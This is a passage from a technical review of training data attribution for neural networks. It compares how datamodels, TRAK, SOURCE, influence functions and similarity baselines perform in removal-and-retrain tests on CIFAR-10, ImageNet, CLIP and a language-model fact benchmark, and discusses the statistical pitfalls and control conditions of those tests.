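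Randomly drawn queries avoid the filter but include some that the network gets wrong from the start. Ilyas and colleagues' networks were 93% accurate, so about seven in 100 random test images would count as misclassified with no removals. Singla and colleagues drew random queries for CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they used only images that four networks classified correctly on average. The share of queries flipped at $k=100$ therefore describes a different population in each protocol.

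### What each readout leaves out

The simplest readout is the share of queries that have flipped by each removal size $k$. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* compares methods this way at several fixed sizes. The share ignores any drop in a query's margin that doesn't cause a flip, even one from 8 to 0.1.

The share is also imprecise when there are few queries. Its standard error can be as large as 5 percentage points with 100 queries, and 9 with the 30 ImageNet queries that Singla and colleagues used. When methods are tested on the same queries, comparing them query by query is more precise. Singla and colleagues also did this, counting the queries for which their method found a smaller, equal or larger set than a rival method.

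They also reduced the whole curve of flipped shares to the area underneath it. If the horizontal axis runs evenly from 0 to 1,280 deletions, a query with estimated support size $s$ contributes

$$1 - \frac{s}{1280}$$

to the average area, and a query that never flips contributes nothing. Halving a support from 1,000 images to 500 adds 0.39 to that query's contribution, while halving one from 40 to 20 adds less than 0.02. The area mostly measures performance on queries that need hundreds of deletions. The most brittle predictions hardly affect it.

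The estimated support size keeps more detail about each query, but it is undefined for queries that are still correct at the largest size. Averaging over only the flipped queries can reverse a comparison. Suppose method A flips 20 easy queries, with an average of 50 deletions each. Method B flips the same 20 with the same number of deletions for each, plus 40 harder ones that take 600 each. The average is 50 for A and 417 for B, although B does at least as well on every query. The median over all queries avoids this problem if more than half of them flip.

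Noise also makes the estimated size uncertain. In the worked example, with a standard deviation of 1 between runs, the crossing at 140 has a standard error of about 18 images when each average uses 20 runs and about 46 when each uses three.

The drop in margin is less sensitive to noise than the other readouts. If the researcher fixes the number of removed examples in advance, random errors in the average margin cancel out over many queries, while a flip count turns some of them into false flips. The drop can also be measured for every query. However, it doesn't show whether any prediction changed, since a drop of 3 flips a prediction with a margin of 2 but not one with a margin of 10.

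Logit scales vary between training recipes, so drops measured on different networks are hard to compare. If a researcher keeps only queries that five networks got right and measures the starting margin on the same five, that margin will tend to be too high, and so will the drop. Measuring the starting margin on new networks trained on the full data removes this bias.

### Averaging, distributions and fixed seeds

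Data support is defined by what a newly trained network would do, on average, without these images, so the test averages results over seeds. K and Søgaard also recommended averaging attribution scores, because scores from one network may not hold for another. Stable scores are not necessarily accurate, though. In their experiments, the methods whose scores changed least between runs were the worst at finding deliberately poisoned training data.

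Averaging over runs can hide a change in how much they vary. Suppose a query's margin has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so practically every network classifies it correctly. If a deletion raises the standard deviation to 2 without changing the mean, and the margins are normally distributed, 16% of the retrained networks will misclassify the query. A test that compares only mean margins would show no effect.

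*Distributional Training Data Attribution* aims to predict the change in the whole distribution of outputs. It defines an example's influence as a difference between the outputs of many networks trained with it and many trained without it. This can be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match the other.

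In a small regression task, deleting the example with the largest Wasserstein distance changed the mean prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A different example had the largest effect on the mean. On MNIST, the method identified training images whose removal it predicted would lower the variance of the output while hardly changing its mean, and retraining confirmed this.

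Estimating the spread or full distribution of results across repeated training runs can show how reliable training is, for example whether deleting some images makes the result depend more on luck. This takes more runs than estimating a mean.

The opposite approach removes the randomness. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix the initial weights, the batch order and every other random choice, so that the trained network depends only on the data. They call this *single-model* data attribution. Their starting point is a split of the prediction error. If $\hat f$ is a method's prediction and $f$ is the output of one training run on the reduced data, then

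$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

A better method can reduce the first term. The second term is training noise, which no method can predict from the data. It becomes zero if the random choices in training are held fixed.

In this setting, a removal test takes only one run per query and size, so 100 queries at six sizes take at most 600 runs. The test shows whether this particular network would have been wrong without these images, which is useful for explaining a model already in use. Choosing training data for the next model requires the average over seeds, because a flip under one seed may not happen under another.

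Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a method that perfectly predicts individual models would also give the average, by averaging its predictions over many seeds, but a method that perfectly predicts the average may be wrong about every individual model.

Reusing a seed is not enough to fix the random choices. If a researcher deletes 100 images and reshuffles the rest with the same seed, the batches still change. MAGIC avoids this by leaving each example to be removed in its batch and setting its weight in the loss to zero.

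MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in the examples' weights change the gradient of the output only slightly. Standard training recipes often lack this property. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then ignore how the data affects those first steps.

MAGIC computes its scores by differentiating through the whole training run. This takes three to five times as long as training one network, or about 15 minutes per query on CIFAR-10. Scoring 100 queries therefore takes about 25 GPU-hours before the removal test begins.

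When Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, their predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, against 0.25 for existing methods. The correlation fell as they deleted larger subsets, up to 20%. They did not test top-$k$ removal, which is harder to predict in one respect. The scores come from a linear approximation around the full dataset, and deleting the images that matter most to a query changes the query's margin much more than deleting a random subset of the same size.

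### What a paper has to report

Three papers that trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 used three recipes. Ilyas and colleagues trained for 24 epochs and blanked out a random square in each training image. Bae and colleagues trained for 25 epochs with twice the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and did not list blanking among their augmentations. Singla and colleagues used 24 epochs and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence. Since a query's support depends on the training procedure, their counts could differ even with identical rankings. To reproduce a removal test, a reader needs to know:

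- the full training recipe, including whether the number of epochs or the number of steps stays fixed after a deletion;
- how many queries there were, how the researchers chose them, and whether the runs used for choosing them also supplied the starting margins;
- which removal sizes they tried, whether they used a grid or bisection, whether they stopped at the first flip, and how they counted queries that never flipped;
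- how many networks they trained at each size, how much the margins varied between runs, and whether different sizes and methods shared seeds;
- whether "misclassified on average" means a negative mean margin or a majority of wrong networks;
- whether the reported set sizes come from interpolation, by how much the researchers enlarged them, and what share of flips they confirmed with new seeds.

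## How many removals each method needs

The main removal tests of datamodels, TRAK and SOURCE date from 2022, 2023 and 2024, and all three used small classifiers. Their ranking of the methods is out of date, but each flip they found still sets an upper bound on the query's support for the same network and training recipe.

### Datamodels and their first rivals

Ilyas and colleagues estimated that deleting 250 or fewer training examples, chosen separately for each query, would flip a ResNet-9's predictions on about half of 300 random CIFAR-10 queries. Deleting fewer than 100 would flip over a quarter, and deleting fewer than 40 would flip a fifth. With the best of the other methods they tried, flipping a fifth required more than 600 deletions.

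The 250 images are 0.5% of the training set, although Ilyas and colleagues give the share as 0.4%. That would be 200 images, which is close to the figure in their introduction of under 200 for the same half of the queries. Their search adds 20%, which would raise 200 to 240, so one number may come from before that increase and the other from after it, but they don't explain the difference.

At 93% accuracy, the networks probably misclassified about 21 of the 300 queries before any deletions. Without those, 250 deletions flip about 129 of the remaining 279 queries (46%), and 40 deletions flip about 39 (14%).

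The same correction matters more for the other methods, because Ilyas and colleagues ran them on only 100 of the queries. A fifth of 100 is 20 images, of which about seven were probably wrong already, so the figure of 600 deletions is based on roughly 13 real flips. Chance is still unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 600 to 40, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

The regression that fits a datamodel penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. When Ilyas and colleagues deleted random groups of up to 2,560 images with zero weight, the query's margin hardly changed. So when removing a few hundred images flips half of the queries, the effect depends on which images are removed, not just how many.

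### Margin drops, and how strong the rivals were

Ilyas and colleagues also compared the average drop in margin after removing each method's top $k$ images. This comparison avoids the interpolation used to estimate support sizes and includes queries that never flip. Datamodels caused much larger drops than any other method. TracIn came second, followed by distance in the network's last hidden layer.

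Ilyas and colleagues tested whether datamodels, which draw on 300,000 networks, lead simply because they average away training noise. They averaged the rankings that hidden-layer distance produced in up to 1,000 networks, and the drop in margin was no larger than with one network. Switching to a different distance measure also made little difference, except that plain dot products did poorly.

Bae and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The table shows each method's LDS using scores from one training run and scores averaged over ten. TRAK is an exception because each of its ten networks trains on a random half of the data.

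| Method | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Averaging scores over several networks hardly helped representation similarity and TracIn, so training noise is probably not what limits them. It helped influence functions and TRAK a great deal, enough for TRAK to overtake TracIn. The methods' ranking can therefore depend on how many networks are used.

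The influence functions in the 2022 comparison were a weak version. Ilyas and colleagues followed Koh and Liang in applying them only to the last linear layer, which in this ResNet-9 turns 128 features into ten logits and has 1,280 weights. For that layer, the gradient of the loss on an example is the outer product of the error $e$ (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, coded as ones and zeros) and the features $h$. Leaving out the Hessian, the score of training image $z$ for query $q$ is

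$$(e_q^\top e_z)\,(h_q^\top h_z).$$

The first factor measures how closely the network's errors on the two images agree, and the second measures how similar the network's features for them are. If the network fits a training image almost perfectly, $e_z$ is close to zero and so is the score, even if the image strongly influenced the earlier layers. The Hessian rescales these terms, but it can't restore information about layers that the calculation leaves out.

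The other methods also had only half as many networks per deletion set as datamodels, which makes their estimates noisier. Many of their estimated sets failed to flip the query's prediction on retraining, so the true gap may be wider than published. The experiment shows that datamodels beat these particular implementations by a wide margin, but not that influence functions in general need 600 deletions.

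### TRAK with 100 networks

Park and colleagues ran the same search in 2023 with TRAK scores in place of datamodel weights, and found that scores from 100 networks were about as effective as datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks. They describe the result as a lower bound on brittleness, or equivalently an upper bound on support size.

TRAK needs much less compute than datamodels. In Park and colleagues' timings on CIFAR-10, TRAK took about one minute per network, including the gradients, and datamodels took half a minute. At those rates, 100 networks for TRAK take under two hours on one GPU, and 50,000 for datamodels take about 17 days. Testing the scores then takes longer than computing them, because a single query requires 160 training runs.

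The comparison used 50,000 networks, a sixth of the 300,000 behind the original datamodel counts. It doesn't establish whether TRAK also matches the full-size datamodels, which may well depend on how much the datamodel ranking improves with the additional networks.

TRAK and datamodels may choose different images even though their flip counts are similar. Park and colleagues computed the rank correlation between TRAK scores and datamodel weights over the training images with non-zero datamodel weights. It was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 networks and 0.19 with 20, compared with 0.00 for TracIn and 0.03 for influence functions. Two rankings with a correlation of 0.26 can disagree a lot, but they could still produce similar counts if they agree mainly near the top or if they find different flipping sets for the same query.

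TRAK might need even less compute. When Park and colleagues took 100 checkpoints from five training runs instead of from 100 separate runs, the LDS on CIFAR-10 fell only from 0.355 to 0.329. The loss in the removal test may not be as small, because LDS and the removal test can rank methods differently.

### SOURCE on four tasks

Bae and colleagues ran the removal test on four classification tasks in 2024. They compared SOURCE with representation similarity, TracIn, TRAK, influence functions and random removal of examples from the query's class. This time the influence functions covered nearly the whole network, because they approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which splits each layer's part of the Hessian into factors small enough to invert.

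Two of the tasks were ordinary image classification. Bae and colleagues trained a three-layer network on about a tenth of FashionMNIST and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For the third task, RTE, they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the fourth, RotatedMNIST, a network first learned handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then digits rotated by 30 degrees. The queries came from the 30-degree group, but the test deleted images only from the first stage.

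Removing the images SOURCE selected flipped more predictions than removing those the other methods selected. The improvement was larger where the assumptions of influence functions fail, as they do in the two-stage RotatedMNIST task. SOURCE can treat the two stages as separate segments and attribute the prediction to the first alone. TRAK and influence functions can't separate the stages, so Bae and colleagues pooled the data from both for these methods, which put them at a disadvantage. The RotatedMNIST result is good evidence that modelling the order of training helps, but we can learn little from it about which method would find better images in a single ordinary run.

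SOURCE needs few networks. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times the compute of EK-FAC influence functions on one training run. On FashionMNIST, Bae and colleagues also tried a method that trains 512 networks on random halves of the data and scores each image by how much the query's average margin differs between networks trained with and without it. Its LDS was 0.11, against 0.46 for SOURCE from a single run. Datamodels also rely on retraining on random subsets, which seems to work well only with far more than 512 networks.

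This comparison did not include datamodels, and earlier results don't show whether SOURCE beats them. TRAK matched datamodels in 2023 and SOURCE beat TRAK in 2024, but the TRAK that matched datamodels used 100 networks, while Bae and colleagues used at most ten. In Park and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, TRAK's LDS was 0.271 with 20 networks and 0.355 with 100, although other settings may also have differed between those runs. So the TRAK that SOURCE beat may have been performing well below its best.

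### Why SOURCE can lose on LDS and win on removal

On CIFAR-10, SOURCE did best on the removal test, although it did not have the highest LDS with scores averaged over several runs. An invented query shows how both can be true. Suppose each training image raises or lowers the query's margin by a fixed amount. A hundred strong images each raise it by 0.04, and 10,000 weak images each change it by 0.01, half raising it and half lowering it. The margin is 3 with all of these images and −1 without any of them.

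Method A scores the strong images correctly and gives every other image zero, while method B scores the weak images correctly and gives the strong ones zero. With A's scores, the removal test deletes strong images and flips the query's prediction after 76 removals, since 76 × 0.04 = 3.04. With B's scores, it deletes the weak images that help the query and needs 301 removals.

For the LDS, each image has an even chance of being in a random half of the data, so an image with effect $w$ adds $w^2/4$ to the variance of the margin. The strong images together contribute

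$$100 \times \frac{0.04^2}{4} = 0.04,$$

and the weak ones contribute

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{0.01^2}{4} = 0.25.$$

The correlation between a method's predictions and the true margins is the square root of the share of variance the method captures. That gives $\sqrt{0.04/0.29} \approx 0.37$ for A and $\sqrt{0.25/0.29} \approx 0.93$ for B, and the rank correlation used in the LDS is nearly the same. B gets a much higher LDS but needs four times as many deletions. The weak images matter for random halves because there are so many of them, but a test that deletes the top few hundred images leaves most of the weak ones in the training set.

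The example shows that the two CIFAR-10 results are compatible, but not that SOURCE is better at the top of its ranking and worse further down. Bae and colleagues don't test this, and there are at least three other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the two tests used different scores. On CIFAR-10, SOURCE had the highest LDS except when every method combined ten networks. Bae and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed the other methods with scores from a single run. They don't specify whether the rankings in the removal test came from one run or ten. If they came from one, both tests put SOURCE first on single-run scores, so the tests don't disagree.

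The two tests also use different amounts of data. The LDS result comes from random halves of the training set, while deleting 250 CIFAR-10 images leaves 99.5% of it. In a linear regression simulation by Ilyas and colleagues, datamodels fitted on small subsets were better at predicting the effect of removing all examples with a common feature, and those fitted on large subsets were better for rare features. On CIFAR-10, the subset size also affected which removals datamodels predicted well.

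Two findings count against this second explanation. Bae and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods typically stayed the same across subset sizes. The TRAK scores that did well in Park and colleagues' removal test came from networks trained on random subsets, so scores fitted far from the full dataset can still work when few examples are removed.

The last possibility is chance. For the LDS on CIFAR-10, Bae and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of 100 subsets and averaged over up to 2,000 queries. The removal test used only 100 queries and three networks for each removal size. A lead of a few queries could easily be noise, but a lead of 20 would be hard to explain by chance.

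Running both tests on the same SOURCE scores would answer the first question. To check whether SOURCE works better on the highest-scored images, one could also compute the correlation for random subsets of the top 1,000, leaving the rest of the training set in place. A method that works well only on the highest-scored images should do well on this test and badly on random halves of the full dataset.

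### Counts from different papers

The table lists the results. "Networks" means the number of networks trained to produce the scores, excluding those retrained for the removal test.

| Method | Task | Networks | Deletions | Share of queries flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels (Ilyas and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300,000 | under 40 | 20% |
| Datamodels (Ilyas and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300,000 | under 100 | over 25% |
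| Datamodels (Ilyas and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300,000 | 250 or fewer | about 50% |
| Best other method (Ilyas and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | up to 1,000 | over 600 | 20% |
| TRAK (Park and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 100 | same search as for datamodels | about as many as datamodels from 50,000 networks |
| SOURCE (Bae and colleagues) | FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, RTE, RotatedMNIST | 1 or 10 | up to six sizes per query | more than representation similarity, TracIn, TRAK or influence functions |

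These figures can be used to rank methods only within the same experiment, most obviously because datasets differ in size. A count of 250 is 0.5% of CIFAR-10 but about 4% of the roughly 6,000 FashionMNIST images that Bae and colleagues trained on. Percentages aren't comparable either, because the number of images that support a query needn't grow in proportion to the dataset. If a query depends on 40 closely related images, adding thousands of unrelated ones leaves that number at about 40 but lowers the percentage.

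The queries also differ. Bae and colleagues filtered out queries that the networks got wrong before any removals, so at small $k$ the same ranking will flip a smaller share of their queries than of a random sample.

The two counting rules can give different numbers for the same query and ranking. Suppose the margin crosses zero after 170 deletions. A search that tries 160 and then 320, without interpolating, records a flip at 320. Ilyas and colleagues would estimate the crossing at 170 and add 20%, which gives 204. The search with three networks per size is also more likely to record a false flip.

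In both tasks, the test can delete only part of the training data. BERT learned about language from other text before it saw any RTE examples, and the test can't delete that text. In RotatedMNIST, the test leaves the second-stage images in place, and they may be enough to keep the prediction correct. If a query's prediction is still correct after 500 deletions in either task, the method may have ranked the examples poorly, or the prediction may depend mostly on data the test can't delete.

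### Newer influence functions and a common test

Much recent work on influence functions reports the LDS instead of a flip count. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, trained classifiers on four image datasets, from MNIST to photographs of food, and obtained an LDS between 0.43 and 0.50 on each. They also inspected the highest-scored images by eye and checked whether the scores could find planted wrong labels. They did not delete the top images and retrain, so their results don't give a flip count, and the invented query shows that one can't be calculated from the LDS.

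Zhu and Cangelosi got an LDS of 0.47 on their FashionMNIST task, close to the 0.45 that Bae and colleagues measured for influence functions averaged over ten runs. The agreement may be a coincidence, because one network was convolutional and the other fully connected. Both values are far above the 0.037 that Park and colleagues reported for influence functions on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a harder dataset and Park and colleagues used a different approximation, but the gap is another reason not to treat the 2022 flip counts as the limit of what influence functions can do.

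MAGIC has no flip count either. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* reports the share of queries flipped, but a new method's share can be compared only with the shares of methods tested alongside it.

A direct comparison of datamodels, TRAK and SOURCE would not take much compute. Ilyas and colleagues released their fitted datamodels, so nobody needs to retrain the 300,000 networks used to fit them. With 100 queries, six removal sizes and three networks per size, testing three methods takes at most 5,400 training runs, or about two days on one GPU at 34 seconds per run. A second batch of networks to confirm each flip would add at most 900 runs. The experiment would have to use the original training recipe, because a datamodel predicts how networks trained that way behave. TRAK and SOURCE would need fresh scores from networks trained with the same recipe.

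## Random and nearest-neighbour removal as controls

Researchers add control arms to test whether a much simpler way of choosing images would flip as many predictions as datamodels, TRAK or SOURCE. In these arms, they delete the same number of training examples, chosen by a simple rule, and retrain in the same way. Running the three methods on the same queries would show only which of them flips the most predictions.

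### What each control rules out

*Uniform random removal* deletes $k$ examples from the whole training set. It shows the effect of having less data, which is tiny when a few hundred CIFAR-10 images are missing. Running it through the same search also shows how often training noise alone produces a false flip. For image generators, which have no label to flip, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* reports that random removal lowers the similarity between an image and its regenerated version by about 2 to 3%.

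*Same-class random removal* deletes $k$ random examples from the query's own class. For an automobile query, removing 250 images uniformly at random deletes about 25 automobiles, while an attribution method may delete 250, or 5% of the class. Losing that many automobiles might make the network less likely to predict "automobile", whichever ones are removed. The same-class control removes just as many, so any extra flips under the attribution method must come from which automobiles it selected.

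*Nearest-neighbour removal* deletes the $k$ examples most similar to the query, which probably do matter to the prediction. If a method only matches this control, it has found examples that matter, but a similarity search would have found an equally good set. A method that does no better than random removal has not found examples that matter.

### From more flips to better attribution

Suppose method A flips more predictions than method B, and we want to conclude that A attributes better. The argument needs several premises:

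1. Deleting A's top $k$ examples flips more predictions than deleting B's top $k$.
2. The extra flips come from the deletions and not from training noise.
3. A's flips depend on which examples are missing, and not only on how many.
4. They depend on which members of a class are missing, and not only on which class has shrunk.
5. A found these examples by using information about how the model learned, and not only by their resemblance to the query.
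6. A method that is better at the top of its ranking is also better at scoring the remaining examples, including those that work against the prediction.
7. Therefore, A is better at estimating how much each training example contributed.

| Premise | What supports it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. More flips | The removal test itself | B flips as many |
| 2. Not noise | Repeated runs with new seeds, and random removal through the same search | Random removal flips nearly as many as A |
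| 3. Not the amount of data | Uniform random removal | The same result |
| 4. Not the class | Same-class random removal | Random members of the class flip nearly as many |
| 5. Not only resemblance | Nearest-neighbour removal | The query's neighbours flip as many |
| 6. The rest of the ranking | None of these controls | A has the wrong sign or order further down |

If attribution methods A and B each remove 250 examples, the size of the removal can't explain a difference between their results. Random removal is still useful for checking whether either method does better than chance. Differences in class are a more serious problem. If A's top-scored examples are all automobiles and B's include trucks and ships, A could do better simply by sorting images by label.

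Retraining has already confirmed that A's examples matter, even without Premise 5. We need Premise 5 to credit the result to A's mathematics and to expect A to work where resemblance is misleading.

None of the controls supports premise 6, because they all concern the examples that A ranks highest. With $k=250$ on CIFAR-10, the test ignores the order of the other 49,750 images. A method could give every harmful image the wrong sign and get the same result, as long as none of them reached the top 250. Deleting the most negative examples and checking whether the margin rises would test part of the premise.

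Nearest neighbours have no negative scores. One remedy is to count similar images with the query's label as positive and those with other labels as negative. This rule would sometimes be wrong, as with some of Koh and Liang's handwritten 7s.

### Similar images from a single network

Singla and colleagues tested how far visual similarity alone could go. Their ranking uses the training images and their labels, but nothing from the classifier whose predictions it is meant to explain:

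1. Train one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without labels, using MoCo, a scheme in which the network learns to match two altered versions of the same picture.
2. Use this network to compute embeddings of the query and of every training image in the query's class.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the query's embedding from all the others.
4. Rank the training images by their position relative to this classifier's boundary, with those most like the query at the top.

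Fitting a classifier, which gives more weight to whatever distinguishes the query from the rest of its class, worked better than plain distance. MoCo features led to smaller flipping sets than features from the same architecture trained with labels, which may be part of the reason hidden-layer distance did poorly for Ilyas and colleagues. Restricting the ranking to the query's class also helped. Singla and colleagues chose MoCo because it gave the best removal and relabelling results, which slightly favours their baseline if they used the same 100 queries for the choice and the final comparison.

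They tested 100 CIFAR-10 queries, deleting up to 1,280 training examples and training five ResNet-9 networks for each deletion size. They also ran a relabelling test like that of Ilyas and colleagues. The table also includes the linear datamodeling score (LDS), and a dash marks results that they give only as curves.

| Method | Networks behind the scores | Flipped by under 500 deletions | Flipped by up to 1,280 deletions | Flipped by relabelling under 30 | LDS |
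|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 23% | 55% | 47% | 0.08 |
| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% | – | 0.15 |
| TRAK | 100 | – | – | 20% | 0.22 |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23% | 31% | – | 0.24 |
| Datamodels | 300,000 | – | – | 50% | 0.56 |

Similarity did as well as or better than datamodels from 10,000 networks, but worse than datamodels from 50,000. Compared with the latter, it found a smaller removal set for 16 queries, an equal one for 44 and a larger one for 40. The 40-to-16 split is unlikely to be chance. Many of the ties may be queries that neither method flipped, since similarity failed to flip 45.

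With 300,000 networks, only 14 queries were ties. Similarity could not flip 45 queries, and if a query that neither method flips counts as a tie, datamodels flipped at least 31 of those 45. So the near-parity with the full datamodels that Singla and colleagues claim holds for relabelling, but not for removal.

Relabelling probably favours similarity. As in logistic regression, deleting an image that the network fits almost perfectly may have little effect, even though giving it a wrong label could do great damage. If many of a query's nearest neighbours are like this, relabelling them trains the network to give the wrong answer for images like the query, whether or not it learned the right one from them. The 47% therefore shows that relabelling a query's neighbours is an effective way to change its prediction, but not that the neighbours produced the original prediction.

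The removal result has a different weakness: Singla and colleagues did not compare it with removing random images, either from the whole training set or from the query's class. Random removal from the whole set would almost certainly have done much worse, since the margin moved little when Ilyas and colleagues deleted 2,560 images with zero datamodel weight. Random removal from the query's class might not have done much worse. Between 500 and 1,280 deletions, the share of predictions flipped rose by 32 percentage points for similarity and by 8 for datamodels from 10,000 networks. Similarity deletes only images from the query's class, and 1,280 images are 26% of that class, so some of its lead could come from shrinking the class, regardless of which images were removed.

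A ranking that ignores the classifier flipped 23% of the queries with fewer than 500 deletions, so beating uniform random removal is weak evidence that a method captures anything about the model. Information about the model did help with the most brittle predictions. Singla and colleagues also ranked images by the cosine similarity between the classifier's loss gradients for each image and for the query. This found more flips than MoCo features among queries that needed fewer than 200 deletions, but did worse overall.

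The LDS column is evidence against premise 6. Datamodels from 10,000 networks had three times the LDS of similarity but flipped fewer queries, so similarity was better at the top of the ranking but worse over the whole ranking. The comparison isn't exact, because Singla and colleagues had to modify their method to compute an LDS. They used plain distance, made the score negative when the labels differed, and set scores outside the top 5% to zero.

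#### Another architecture and a larger dataset

Singla and colleagues then deleted the same images and retrained a different architecture, MobileNetV2. TRAK from 100 networks and datamodels from 50,000, both computed for ResNet-9, lost much of their accuracy and now did worse than similarity. Datamodels from 300,000 networks also got worse but stayed ahead of similarity. Their remaining lead can't come only from peculiarities of ResNet-9, so these datamodels probably capture something about the data that visual resemblance misses.

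On ImageNet, removing fewer than 16 of the most similar training examples flipped four of 30 queries, and removing fewer than 130 flipped 16. TRAK, with one or four networks, needed many more deletions. TRAK had matched datamodels on CIFAR-10 with 100 networks, but Singla and colleagues stopped at four because the scores already took up 160 GB. They also trained only one network per removal size. Their ImageNet networks were 67% accurate, so the next network could easily misclassify, by chance, a query that earlier ones had classified correctly. Removing random examples as a control would have shown how many of the 16 flips happened by chance.

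### Image–caption pairs

Park and colleagues ran two removal experiments in which similarity-based removal did much worse. One used CLIP models, which learn to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. They trained the models on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and picked 100 random image–caption pairs from the validation set as queries. For each query and method, they deleted the top-ranked training pairs, trained ten new models, and measured how far the cosine similarity between the query's image and caption embeddings fell.

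Park and colleagues normalised the measure by dividing each similarity by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of all image–caption similarities in the dataset. A fall of 1 would therefore cover most of the range between a poorly matched pair and a well matched one.

Deleting 400 pairs chosen by TRAK, under 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity by 0.36. Deleting the query's 400 nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11, and deleting the pairs chosen by TracIn had no significant effect. There was no random-removal control, but the TracIn result partly makes up for this, since losing 400 pairs was evidently not enough by itself to weaken the association.

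The neighbours were the training examples with the highest average of image similarity and caption similarity, measured in the CLIP model's own embeddings. Removing them likely had a weak effect because, within each batch, CLIP's loss pulls an image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the others. A training photograph that looks like the query but has a different caption can therefore weaken the association between the query's image and caption. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, the nearest neighbour, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative TRAK score. If that estimate is right, deleting the picture would strengthen the query's association and partly offset the effect of deleting helpful neighbours.

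For CIFAR-10, Singla and colleagues avoided much of this problem by ranking only images with the query's label, but this isn't possible for captions because they have no such label.

### Facts in a language model

Park and colleagues' other experiment used FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark for tracing a language model's factual answers to the passages it learned them from. Each passage is annotated with the facts it states. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a pretrained language model with 300 million parameters, on about 1.56 million passages, and selected 50 facts that the model answered incorrectly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards.

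The similarity method was BM25, a standard search formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. It was the best at finding the annotated passages, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over queries, of one divided by the position of the highest-ranked correct passage.

They then merged the top 500 passages for each of the 50 facts, removed them all at once and fine-tuned eight models on what was left. For comparison, they did the same with every annotated passage for those facts.

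| Passages removed | Number | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked by TRAK | 17,914 | 34% |
| Top-ranked by BM25 | 18,146 | 10% |
| Annotated as stating the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

BM25 removed slightly more passages than TRAK, so the amount of data removed doesn't explain the gap. The strangest result is in the last row, where models fine-tuned without any passage annotated as stating these facts still got most of them right. Park and colleagues suggest that some annotations may be missing, that the model may combine facts from several passages, or that it may learn from the form of a sentence. For example, a passage stating that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it answer that a person from Korea is Korean. Pretraining may also have nearly taught the model some of these facts, so that a little related text was enough.

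The starting accuracy is 100% because Park and colleagues selected facts that a fine-tuned model got right. If they used a single model to select the facts, a new model trained on all the passages would probably get a few wrong, and those errors would be included in every fall in the table. Retraining after removing random passages would measure this effect. This control would matter most for the falls of 10% and 12%, which amount to five or six facts, and it wouldn't remove the 24-point gap between TRAK and BM25.

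Each model was trained without the merged list of passages chosen for all 50 facts, so TRAK may have done better partly by finding passages that help with this kind of question in general. Removing each fact's 500 passages separately would show whether TRAK had found the right passages for that fact, but would take 50 times as many training runs.

### Weak baseline or weak embedding

Singla and colleagues' results suggest that similarity is a strong baseline when the embedding is good. The CLIP and FTRACE-TREX results could mean that it is a weak one, which any good attribution method should beat, but the experiments differ in too many ways to settle this. Park and colleagues found neighbours for CLIP with the embedding of the model under study, the kind that did poorly on CIFAR-10. For FTRACE-TREX they used BM25, which compares words without an embedding. They didn't try a strong embedding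 from a separate model in either experiment.

For image classification, the second reading looks right, up to the level of datamodels built from about 10,000 networks. For CLIP, a better embedding would probably narrow the gap but not close it, because no embedding shows whether a similar pair helps or harms. In the FTRACE-TREX experiment, the annotated passages had little effect, so even a perfect search for passages that state the fact would have done badly. A good embedding might still find passages that are related in other ways.

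Calling an embedding good because removing its nearest neighbours flips many predictions can be circular. A fair control would choose the embedding on one set of queries and report results on another.

#### Newer tests on text

Recent work on language models gives conflicting results for similarity, mostly from retrieval tests. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so the model could have learned them only from known documents. Throughout, BM25 was strong at finding those documents, because each invented function or rule had distinctive words, and similarity between the model's final-layer representations was weak. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, consistently corrupted the labels, which broke the overlap in wording between queries and the passages the answers came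 from. On this benchmark, attribution methods beat both BM25 and representation similarity.

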